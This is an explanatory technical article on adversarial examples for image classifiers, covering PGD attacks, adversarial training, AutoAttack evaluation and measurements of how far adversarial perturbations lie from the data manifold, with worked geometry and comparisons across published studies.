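# Off-manifold adversarial examples and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy

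## Adversarial examples, the data manifold and the two accuracies

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong even though the right answer is the same. The input is usually a photograph, and adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice can change a network's label from "cat" to "truck". The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on such altered inputs. This makes it more resistant to attack but usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

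One proposed explanation for that loss is that most adversarial examples lie outside the thin region that real images occupy in the space of all possible pixel arrays. Adversarial training would then partly fit the model to points where no real image occurs. Evaluating this explanation requires exact definitions.

### Classifiers, norms and budgets

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. For an image from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, $d$ is 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). The scores depend on the network's weights $\theta$. Training adjusts these weights to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the true label $y$ a low probability. The most common loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is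 the probability the network gives to the true label. This loss is about 0.01 when $p_y = 0.99$ and about 2.3 when $p_y = 0.1$.

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, which is another list of $d$ numbers, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps its size, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm of $\delta$ is the largest absolute change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, sets the budgets that most work on CIFAR-10 uses, which are 8/255 in ℓ∞, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, or 0.5 in ℓ2. Its ℓ∞ budget for the larger photographs of ImageNet is 4/255.

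In high dimension, a perturbation that is small in ℓ∞ can be large in ℓ2. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value change by about 0.031, and changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify the norm. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) proves that, for two classes on concentric spheres, the boundary with the greatest ℓ∞ distance from both spheres differs from the one with the greatest ℓ2 distance. As the dimension $d$ grows, the ℓ2 margin of the ℓ∞-optimal boundary, relative to the best achievable, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

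Researchers choose budgets small enough that no allowed change should alter the true label, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who is allowed to change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

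Once the norm and budget are fixed, a network has two accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the allowed perturbations include leaving the input unchanged.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

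An attacker with full access to the network can compute how the loss changes as each input value changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this information repeatedly. In the ℓ∞ form that Mądry and colleagues use, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per colour value, and its sign says whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Then comes the projection $\Pi$: any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to the edge of the allowed range. (Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still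 an image.)

Suppose one colour value is 100 on the 0–255 scale, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, and the attack starts from a random point in the allowed range, say 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The attack updates the other 3,071 values in the same way at the same time, and each value's gradient depends on all 3,072.

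The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of full size $\varepsilon$ from the original image, but it is still enough against an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues trained one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 99.2% clean accuracy, and the single-step attack with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

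$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss for the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, and updates the weights. The next step computes its perturbations against the updated network.

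It is not obvious that training on worst-case perturbations works, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for continuously differentiable losses, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the min-max objective. The theorem's conditions fail in practice because networks' activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They also found that adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

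Their CIFAR-10 network was trained against a seven-step attack with step size 2 and a perturbation budget of 8. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

The 50.0% and 45.8% figures come from different attacks on the same network with the same budget. A test image counts towards robust accuracy if no allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify it. A successful attack proves that the network fails on that image, but an attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations and may miss one that works. The image is then wrongly counted as robust, so measured robust accuracy is at or above the true figure. Computing the true figure is infeasible in general, and Croce and colleagues note that the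 problem is NP-hard for norm-limited perturbations even with single-layer networks.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two weaknesses in plain PGD. The first is its fixed step size, which may suit one network and not another. The second is its use of the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident in the right class, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predictions, so a network can look robust purely because of rounding.

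AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are variants of PGD that set their own step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the fourth uses random search and needs no gradients. The model is counted as wrong on an image if any of the four succeeds. One CIFAR-10 defence classified 79.67% of test images correctly under the cross-entropy variant alone, but 40.22% under all four attacks. For all but one of 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

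AutoAttack is still an attack, so its result is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer. Croce and Hein compared the two bounds for one MNIST network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and a certificate guaranteed at least 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points. The bounds are rarely this close. Certificates often guarantee far less than the accuracy measured under attack, especially for networks that were not trained for certification, which is why RobustBench reports only the upper bound.

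AutoAttack is still the standard tool in 2026 (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026), but research groups do not always run it in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits one of the four attacks, uses 40 steps instead of the default 100, and evaluates on a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. A half-point difference between two defences therefore means very little unless both were evaluated the same way.

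### The data manifold

Real data are assumed to lie on or near a surface in the space of all inputs, called the data manifold. A bent wire hanging in a room is a simple example of a manifold. It is one-dimensional because a point on it can be located by a single number, its distance along the wire, while a point in the room needs three coordinates. Seen from close enough, the wire looks like a straight line. A curved sheet of paper is likewise a two-dimensional manifold.

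At any point on the wire, one direction runs along it (the tangent direction) and two independent directions leave it at right angles (the normal directions). The number of independent normal directions is the codimension, which equals the input dimension minus the manifold's dimension. The wire has codimension 2 and the sheet has codimension 1.

For images, the codimension is very large. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses dSprites, a set of synthetic 64 × 64 greyscale pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart. For a given shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position determine the whole picture. The hearts therefore form a four-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional space, with codimension 4,092. Shifting the heart to the right keeps the picture on the manifold, but brightening one pixel in the empty background moves it off,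 because no setting of the four factors produces that picture.

An attacker who can start from any data point and move up to $\varepsilon$ in any direction can reach a tube around the manifold, like the insulation around a wire. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell stress that this tube has the full dimension of the input space, however low-dimensional the manifold is. A robust classifier has to be right throughout the tube, but ordinary training data come only from the manifold.

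Any single perturbation splits into a part along the manifold and a part away from it. Suppose that at some point $x$ the wire runs in the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1, and that the perturbation is $\delta = (0.02, 0.01, 0.02)$, with ℓ2 length 0.03. The amount of $\delta$ along the wire is the dot product $u \cdot \delta = 0.012 + 0.008 = 0.02$. So

- the tangent component is $0.02\,u = (0.012, 0.016, 0)$, with length 0.02;
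- the normal component is what remains, $(0.008, -0.006, 0.02)$, with length about 0.0224.

The two components are perpendicular, so their squared lengths, 0.0004 and 0.0005, add up to the squared length of $\delta$, 0.0009. The angle between $\delta$ and the wire is about 48 degrees. For a $k$-dimensional manifold, a matrix $A$ whose columns are $k$ independent tangent directions replaces $u$, and the tangent component is $A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top\delta$.

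When the dimension $k$ of the data manifold is much smaller than the dimension $d$ of the input space, a perturbation in a uniformly random direction is mostly normal to the manifold. On average, only a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length lies in the tangent directions. For dSprites, this is 4/4,096, or about 0.1%. Adversarial perturbations are not random, so their split between normal and tangent components has to be measured.

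Because a curved manifold bends away from its tangent directions, even a step along a tangent leaves the manifold slightly. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of 0.02 ends about 0.0002 from the circle. One can ignore this distance for small steps on gently curved surfaces, but not for large steps.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, use this geometry to distinguish kinds of adversarial example. An on-manifold adversarial example is a plausible data point with its true label unchanged, such as a slightly restyled handwritten 8 that the network misclassifies. An off-manifold adversarial example has left the manifold. A regular adversarial example comes from an attack constrained only by a norm limit, so it could in principle be either.

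### The manifold as an assumption

The dSprites images are known to lie on a manifold because a program drew them, but for photographs the manifold is a modelling assumption. The assumption is well motivated. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives the example of images of a solid object under changing light, which can vary in only a few ways because of physical laws. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (Jones and Lanners, 2026) offers a similar intuition for natural images, which is that recolouring the background of a photograph still leaves a photograph, whereas changing pixels at random gives noise.

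Jones and Lanners also think that "manifold" is the wrong word. A true manifold has the same dimension everywhere and never branches, and they hold that most real data violate both conditions. Three lines that meet in a Y, for example, are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the junction looks like a line. At the junction, the split into tangent and normal parts has no clear meaning. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) helps with part of the problem by loosening the assumption. It models image data as several separate manifolds of different dimensions, so a dataset has no single codimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) summarises the evidence for this model: images of one class seem to share a region, different classes occupy disconnected regions, and the estimated dimension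 varies from class to class.

Noise also makes "off the manifold" hard to define. A camera sensor adds small random errors to every pixel, so real photographs lie near any smooth surface used to model them, but not exactly on it. If the noise can point in every direction, no nearby point is strictly impossible, and "off the manifold" has to mean "farther from the surface than noise would normally carry a real image". Whether an image is off the manifold is then a matter of degree, and it depends on where one takes the surface to be.

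According to *Manifold learning* (2023), statistical tests of the manifold assumption exist but are not yet practically useful, because they require the manifold's dimension, volume and curvature-related constants, which nobody knows beforehand. *Manifold Hypothesis* (Choi, 2026) shows that repeated noisy observations can, under stated conditions, certify that some smooth surface lies near the source of the data, but not that the source is exactly a manifold. Any claim that an adversarial photograph is off the manifold is therefore a claim about some approximation to the manifold.

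Clean accuracy depends only on the network's answers at points that come from the data, so in principle a network could change its answers everywhere else and keep the same clean accuracy. If training on off-manifold points lowers that accuracy, it must do so indirectly, by changing weights that also determine the network's answers on the data. Yi, Lai and Li (2026) argue in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* that training examples with large normal components do lower clean accuracy, because they distort the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer switches from one class to another. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy are "not necessarily contradicting goals". Both could be right, since a loss of accuracy under today's training methods may still be avoidable.

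## Measuring how far an adversarial example lies from the data

Two numbers describe how an adversarial example leaves the data manifold: the distance from the altered image to the nearest point on the manifold, and the angle between the perturbation and the manifold's tangent directions at the clean image. The angle is 0° for a perturbation along the manifold and 90° for one perpendicular to it. For real images, both numbers depend on how one approximates the manifold. They are also easy to misread, because in a space of thousands of dimensions almost any perturbation makes a large angle with a low-dimensional surface.

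### The angle of a random perturbation

As with the dSprites images, a uniformly random perturbation has on average $k/d$ of its squared length in the tangent directions, because each of $d$ perpendicular directions holds an equal share. This tangential share is $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle to the manifold, so a typical random perturbation has the angle

$$\theta_{\text{chance}} \approx \arccos\sqrt{k/d}.$$

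For CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072, this gives about 85° if $k = 20$, 78° if $k = 128$ and 74° if $k = 233$. The chance angle falls below 45° only if $k$ is more than half of $d$. Random angles also vary very little. Their standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2d}$ radians for almost any $k$, which is 0.7° for CIFAR-10, so nearly all of them lie within 3° of the chance angle. (The expected share is still $k/d$ when each colour value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, which is the natural random counterpart of an ℓ∞ attack.)

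An angle of 80° therefore means little until one knows $k$. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, express the same baseline as the fraction of a random vector's length that lies in the tangent space, $\sqrt{k/d}$. They used interpolation to enlarge 32 × 32 digit images with a known ten-dimensional manifold to 256 × 256. The structure of the manifold did not change, but this baseline fell from 0.1 to 0.012. The tangential fractions they measured for several kinds of network gradient also fell.

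### Projecting onto a known generator

The cleanest distance measurement uses images drawn by a program. Stutz, Hein and Schiele built such a dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, as described in their *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. The program applies 112 random transformations to each letter in each typeface and draws the results as 28 × 28 images. Once the letter and typeface are fixed, six numbers determine the image: two for position, two for shear, one for scale and one for rotation.

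To project an adversarial example onto this manifold, they kept the letter and typeface of the clean image and searched for the six numbers that produce the image closest to the adversarial one. The search took 100 steps of a gradient-based optimiser, and more steps didn't improve the match. They then measured the ℓ2 distance between the adversarial example and the closest image found. This is an upper bound on the distance to the manifold, because the search can miss the closest image.

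Stutz and colleagues attacked ordinary classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and measured 4,377 regular adversarial examples, all of which lay clearly off the manifold. The closest image was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was roughly the length of the perturbation. They conclude that regular adversarial examples leave the manifold in an almost orthogonal direction.

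The manifold is exact here, so the finding that the examples left it doesn't depend on an approximation. The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence about adversarial examples in particular, because random perturbations are also nearly orthogonal to the manifold. With $k = 6$ and $d = 784$, a random perturbation makes an angle of about 85° with the manifold, and its distance from the tangent space is 99.6% of its length. A histogram of distances would look much the same whether or not adversarial perturbations favoured normal directions. Holding the typeface fixed also narrows the manifold, so a perturbation that moved a letter towards a neighbouring typeface would count as leaving it.

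### Nearest neighbours

EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, has no generating program, so Stutz and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of each adversarial example and subtracted the clean test image from each neighbour. The 50 difference vectors span a flat patch that approximates the manifold near that image. A least-squares fit finds the part of the perturbation that the patch can reproduce, and the length of the remainder is the distance to the manifold.

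The remainder was again about as long as the perturbation. A random perturbation would leave a remainder about 97% as long, because a random direction makes an angle of about 75° with a 50-dimensional patch in 784 dimensions. A more informative result comes from comparing these regular adversarial examples with ones that Stutz and colleagues found by searching along a learned approximation of the manifold. Those lay clearly closer to the patch, so the method does distinguish perturbations that follow the data from perturbations that don't.

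The patch passes through the clean image by construction, so that image's distance from it is always zero. In the supplement, the neighbours are instead centred on their own mean, which gives clean test images a non-zero distance too. Regular adversarial examples can still be distinguished from clean images by their distance, both on EMNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

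The method's main weakness is that neighbours in a dataset are some distance apart. A straight line from one handwritten 8 to another cuts across any curve in the manifold between them, so the patch can include directions that leave the manifold and miss directions that lie along it. Stutz and colleagues call the approximation crude. The method also needs the clean image, because it projects the perturbation rather than the altered image. Someone who has only the altered image can't use the method to detect an attack.

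### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) fits one flat subspace to the whole dataset. It finds the direction along which the images vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The first $k$ directions span a $k$-dimensional approximation of the data, and the part of a perturbation outside it counts as off-manifold.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows that most of the variance in two image datasets lies in far fewer dimensions than the input has. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, 98 principal components hold 90% of the variance and 216 hold 95%. For MNIST, which has 784 input dimensions, the counts are 86 and 153.

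The choice between 90% and 95% is arbitrary, but it matters a good deal for angles. For CIFAR-10, the chance angle is 79.7° with the 98 components kept at 90%, and 74.6° with the 216 kept at 95%. An attack measured at 77° would therefore look more tangential than chance at 90% but less tangential than chance at 95%.

PCA is exact only for flat data. A circle is one-dimensional, but it takes two principal components to contain it, so for curved data the number of components exceeds the manifold's dimension. The subspace then contains many images that are nothing like the data, and their PCA distance is zero. The components also omit 5% or 10% of the variance, so even a clean photograph normally has a non-zero distance.

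### The tangent space of an autoencoder

An autoencoder can model a curved manifold. It trains two networks together, an encoder that compresses an image to $k$ numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. As the code varies, the decoder's outputs form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions. To estimate the tangent space at an image, one encodes the image, changes the latent numbers slightly, one at a time, and records how the decoded image changes. The resulting $k$ vectors span the estimated tangent space.

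Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, make one small change per latent number. Yi and colleagues sample several points along each latent dimension, decode them all, and keep the first principal component of the results. One can also compute the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent number, and take its leading singular vectors, which are the image directions that respond most strongly to changes in the code. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that these vectors span the true tangent space in the limit of perfect reconstruction. For a real autoencoder they only approximate it, and they do so well only if training went well. *Representation Learning* (2012) gives some evidence that such directions are meaningful, since tangent directions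 extracted this way from autoencoders trained on digits appear to correspond to small shifts and rotations.

The reconstruction error can be much larger than the perturbation under study. For the CIFAR-10 autoencoder of Shamir and colleagues, the average ℓ2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, while their attack needed a perturbation of about 0.3. They therefore measured the tangent space at a point about 26 times as far from the clean image as the adversarial example. (They also report a mean squared error of 0.0001. If that is an average per colour value, it implies a distance of about 0.55, which is inconsistent with 7.88 but still exceeds 0.3.) The tangent space could still be nearly right if the manifold bends slowly, but the autoencoder provides no way to check whether it does.

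Bordt and colleagues avoided this mismatch by changing the data. For digits, they generated a new dataset from the decoder, so its ten-dimensional manifold is known exactly. For CIFAR-10, they replaced every photograph with its reconstruction from a 144-number code, so the images lie on the decoder's surface. However, the classifier they measured was trained only on these reconstructions rather than real photographs.

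The experimenter also chooses the code length $k$. If the code is too short, it leaves out real variation, which then counts as off-manifold. If it is too long, it includes directions that aren't real variation, and these count as on-manifold. Bordt and colleagues point out that the best models of this type in 2022 needed codes almost as large as the image. When $k$ equals $d$, every perturbation is 100% tangential, so the measurement is useless.

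### What the measured angles show

Yi and colleagues measured the angles between adversarial examples and the tangent space for VGG-16, a standard image classifier, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The angles averaged 74° and ranged from 57° to 81°. The tangential components averaged 0.34 in length and ranged from 0.19 to 0.58, though the figure's caption appears to swap the minimum and maximum. They take the variety of angles as a sign that this geometry matters in adversarial training, and they built a training method on it.

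The figure doesn't include a baseline or the latent dimension. The paper's appendix gives a latent dimension of 128 for the autoencoder in the main CIFAR-10 experiments and 64 in a side comparison. A random perturbation would have an angle of about 78.2° if the figure uses 128, or about 81.7° if it uses 64. Either way, the adversarial perturbations were on average more tangential than random ones. At 74°, 7.6% of the squared length is tangential and 92.4% is normal to the manifold. For a random perturbation with $k = 128$, the tangential share would be 4.2%.

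The spread of the angles is harder to attribute to chance. Random perturbations would stay within about 3° of 78.2°, but the measured angles go as low as 57°, where the tangential share is about 30%. At least relative to this autoencoder, adversarial perturbations are much more tangential for some images than for others.

Shamir and colleagues compare their measurements with a random baseline. They divide the length of the whole perturbation by the length of its tangential part, so a ratio above the chance value indicates a preference for normal directions. Only CIFAR-10 showed this preference, with an average ratio of 5.59 against 4.89 by chance. The average was 3.68 against 7 for MNIST and 5.5 against 6.48 for ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because even a linear classifier can handle it.

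The table gives these ratios as angles, which are approximate because the ratios are averages. It also includes two results from Bordt and colleagues, who measured the gradient of the predicted class's score. The first step of an ℓ2 attack follows a closely related gradient.

| Measurement | $k$ | $d$ | Chance angle | Measured angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir and colleagues, MNIST, ℓ2 attack | 16 | 784 | 81.8° | 74.2° |
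| Shamir and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (planes and cars), ℓ2 attack | 128 | 3,072 | 78.2° | 79.7° |
| Shamir and colleagues, ImageNet (goldfish and sharks), ℓ2 attack | 3,584 | 150,528 | 81.1° | 79.5° |
| Bordt and colleagues, generated digits, gradient | 10 | 1,024 | 84.3° | 71.9° |
| Bordt and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (images from a user study), gradient | 144 | 3,072 | 77.5° | 74.3° |
| Yi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attack | 128 (assumed) | 3,072 | 78.2° | 74° |

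Five of the six measured angles are smaller than expected by chance. The exception is on CIFAR-10, where Yi and colleagues found the opposite, probably with the same latent dimension. The two groups used different attacks, classifiers and autoencoders, and Shamir and colleagues trained their autoencoder on only two of the ten classes, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

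Even if the angle between a perturbation and the manifold is smaller than chance, the perturbation may not follow the data. Shamir and colleagues note that image compression works largely by discarding fine detail (high spatial frequencies). An autoencoder's tangent directions are therefore probably smooth patterns. A perturbation with smooth patches would overlap with them more than pixel-by-pixel noise does, even if it resembled nothing in the dataset. A fairer baseline would be random noise as smooth as the attack.

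Two further results look like strong evidence that networks respond mainly to normal directions, but they largely restate the angles. Shamir and colleagues found that the tangential part of a perturbation, applied alone, produced only 8% of the full effect on the network's scores for MNIST, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet. Suppose the network is nearly linear over such a small step, with gradient $g$, and the perturbation is $\delta = cg$ for some constant $c$. If $P$ is the projection onto the tangent space, the tangential part's share of the effect is

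$$\frac{g\cdot P\delta}{g\cdot\delta} = \frac{\lVert Pg\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2} = \cos^2\theta.$$

The angles in the table predict 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%, close to the reported results. For CIFAR-10, the tangent space contains 4.2% of all directions and accounts for about 4% of the effect.

They also confined the attack to the tangent space. On CIFAR-10, it then needed a perturbation of length 1.87 instead of 0.3, about six times as long. By the same linear reasoning, an attack confined to a random 128-dimensional subspace would need a perturbation 4.9 times as long, so most of the extra length comes from having fewer directions to use.

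The angle also depends on the network under attack. On their generated digits, Bordt and colleagues found that the tangential fraction of the gradient's length was 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 (an angle of about 47°) for an adversarially trained one. Yi and colleagues report angles for a network trained on clean images. Adversarial training attacks a network that is becoming robust, so its perturbations may be considerably more tangential than those angles suggest.

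In nearly every case measured, random noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbation has a normal component at least as large. The size of the normal component is therefore unlikely to explain the loss of clean accuracy by itself. If training on off-manifold examples is especially harmful, the harm must come from the particular normal directions in which attacks move the examples.

### Likelihoods and scores

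A generative model offers a measure that doesn't need the clean image. It learns the distribution of the data, and some generative models can compute an image's likelihood, the probability density they assign to it. A low likelihood suggests the image is far from the data. Stutz and colleagues cite earlier experimental evidence that adversarial examples have low probability under the data distribution.

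A simple model, which Bordt and colleagues use in an appendix, shows what a likelihood measures. Suppose that each image is a point $x_M$ on the manifold plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in the normal directions, and let $r$ be the distance from the image $x$ to the manifold. Then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_M(x_M) - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

where $p_M$ is the density along the manifold. The likelihood is low if $r$ is large, but also if $p_M(x_M)$ is small because the image shows something real but rare. A single likelihood can't separate the two.

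The gradient of $\log p(x)$ with respect to the image is called the score. In this model, its normal part points back towards the manifold and has length $r/\sigma^2$, so it is zero on the manifold and grows with distance. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn to estimate the score at many noise levels. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the length of this estimate to judge how close an image is to the data. The estimated scores were typically longer for more strongly perturbed images.

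The length of the score also depends on the noise level used to evaluate it. For an image at distance 0.3 from the manifold, the normal part has length 30 if $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 3.3 if $\sigma = 0.3$, so a score's length is informative only when compared with those of clean images at the same noise level. The score also has a tangential part wherever the density varies along the manifold, so an unusual clean photograph may have a long score too.

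In this model, the normal component of the score depends only on the distance to the manifold and is the same for every class. Random noise with the same normal component as an adversarial perturbation would increase the norm of the score by the same amount, even if the classifier still labelled the noisy image correctly.

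## Why small steps off the data manifold change a network's answer

An adversarial perturbation is more likely to cause a misclassification than random noise of the same length because it points in a direction in which the network's scores change quickly. An explanation of off-manifold adversarial examples therefore has to account for these steep directions, even though no training image lies along them. If the network doesn't use them to classify real images, removing them should not reduce clean accuracy.

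### The tilted boundary

A linear classifier with two inputs already has the problem. Suppose that one class sits at $(1, 0)$ and the other at $(-1, 0)$, so all the data lie on the horizontal axis, and that the classifier chooses a class by the sign of $x_1 + t x_2$. Every value of $t$ gives perfect clean accuracy, because $x_2$ is zero for all the data. But the distance from either point to the decision boundary is

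$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}},$$

which is 1 for $t = 0$ and about 0.1 for $t = 10$. With $t = 10$ the boundary is nearly parallel to the data axis, and the shortest way across it runs almost straight up or down, off the manifold.

Tanay and Griffin proposed one explanation in 2016. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), they argued that decision boundaries tilt relative to the data manifold, so the boundaries pass close to the data along directions in which the data vary little.

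Even a direction in which the data vary only slightly can help separate the classes. Suppose that $x_2$ is 0.01 for most inputs of one class and −0.01 for most of the other, and that $x_1$ is ambiguous for a few inputs. A large $t$ amplifies this small but useful difference, and setting $t$ to zero would lower clean accuracy. Whether a tilt can be removed without lowering clean accuracy depends on whether the data contain such a difference.

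### Codimension and coverage

The linear example has a single off-manifold direction, while images have thousands. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that this number, the codimension, is a key source of adversarial examples. They tested this on two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, one for each class. Both circles lie in one plane of a larger space, and every coordinate outside the plane is zero. Adding coordinates raises the codimension without changing anything else about the data.

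In one experiment, ordinary networks were trained on 1,000 random points from each of two circles. At any codimension, there is a decision boundary that stays a distance of 1 from both circles, but the networks didn't learn it. Their robustness, averaged over 20 training runs, fell steadily as the codimension grew.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, classified the same adversarial examples almost perfectly at every codimension. Pythagoras explains why. If an attack moves a point by $z$ outside the plane, its squared distance to every training point grows by the same $\lVert z\rVert^2$, so the closest training point stays the same. High codimension therefore doesn't make off-manifold adversarial examples inevitable. It gives an attacker many directions to try, and the classifier's behaviour in those directions decides whether any of them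 works. (Nearest-neighbour classifiers are not immune to attack in general. On MNIST, an attack designed for them did succeed, and its adversarial digits began to look like digits of the other class.)

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between single-step perturbations and the space of normal directions, so 0° here means perpendicular to the manifold. Nearly all the angles were below 20°. The table shows the share below 10° and the share expected for a uniformly random direction.

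| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, the attacks align with normal directions clearly more than random perturbations would, but at codimension 500 they align slightly less. The low-codimension result need not indicate a flaw in the network, because one of the normal directions is the radial one, which points from each circle straight at the other. At codimension 1 it is the only normal direction, and a step of length 1 along it can reach the midpoint between the classes, so any sensible classifier is sensitive to it. A direction can therefore be normal to the manifold and still relevant to the label, and later theories differ in how they treat this distinction.

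Adversarial training is meant to make a network robust by training it in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that these balls cover very little of the tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the whole manifold. For a fixed number of training points, the covered fraction tends to zero as the codimension grows.

One can see why on a flat manifold. A point in the tube at distance $r$ from the manifold lies inside a training point's ball only if $a^2 + r^2 \le \varepsilon^2$, where $a$ is the distance between the two points along the manifold. In high dimension, nearly all the volume of the tube is close to its outer surface. With codimension 3,000, the average $r$ is about $0.9997\,\varepsilon$, and at that distance $a$ can be at most about $0.026\,\varepsilon$. The balls could therefore overlap all along the manifold and still cover almost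 none of the tube.

They also compare the number of training points that two classifiers need. Take two parallel flat pieces of dimension $k$, a distance of 2 apart, with one class on each. Let $\delta$ be the greatest distance from any point of the manifold to its nearest training point. A nearest-neighbour classifier is correct throughout the tube if $\delta \le 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$. A classifier with a guarantee only inside balls of radius 1 around the training points needs $\delta \le \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$. The number of points grows as $\delta^{-k}$, so the ball-based classifier needs

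$$\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}}\right)^{k}$$

times as many, which is at least $2^{k/2}$. For $k = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the factor is about 18,000.

The proof allows the ball-based classifier to behave arbitrarily outside the balls, but a real network does not behave arbitrarily there. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore ran adversarial training on two parallel planes, with 450 training points whose unit balls cover both planes. Perturbations smaller than 1, the maximum size used in training, still fooled the network, and the size needed to fool it shrank as the codimension rose. Raising the number of points to 1,682 and then 6,498 helped, as extra data also does for images, but the network never matched a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

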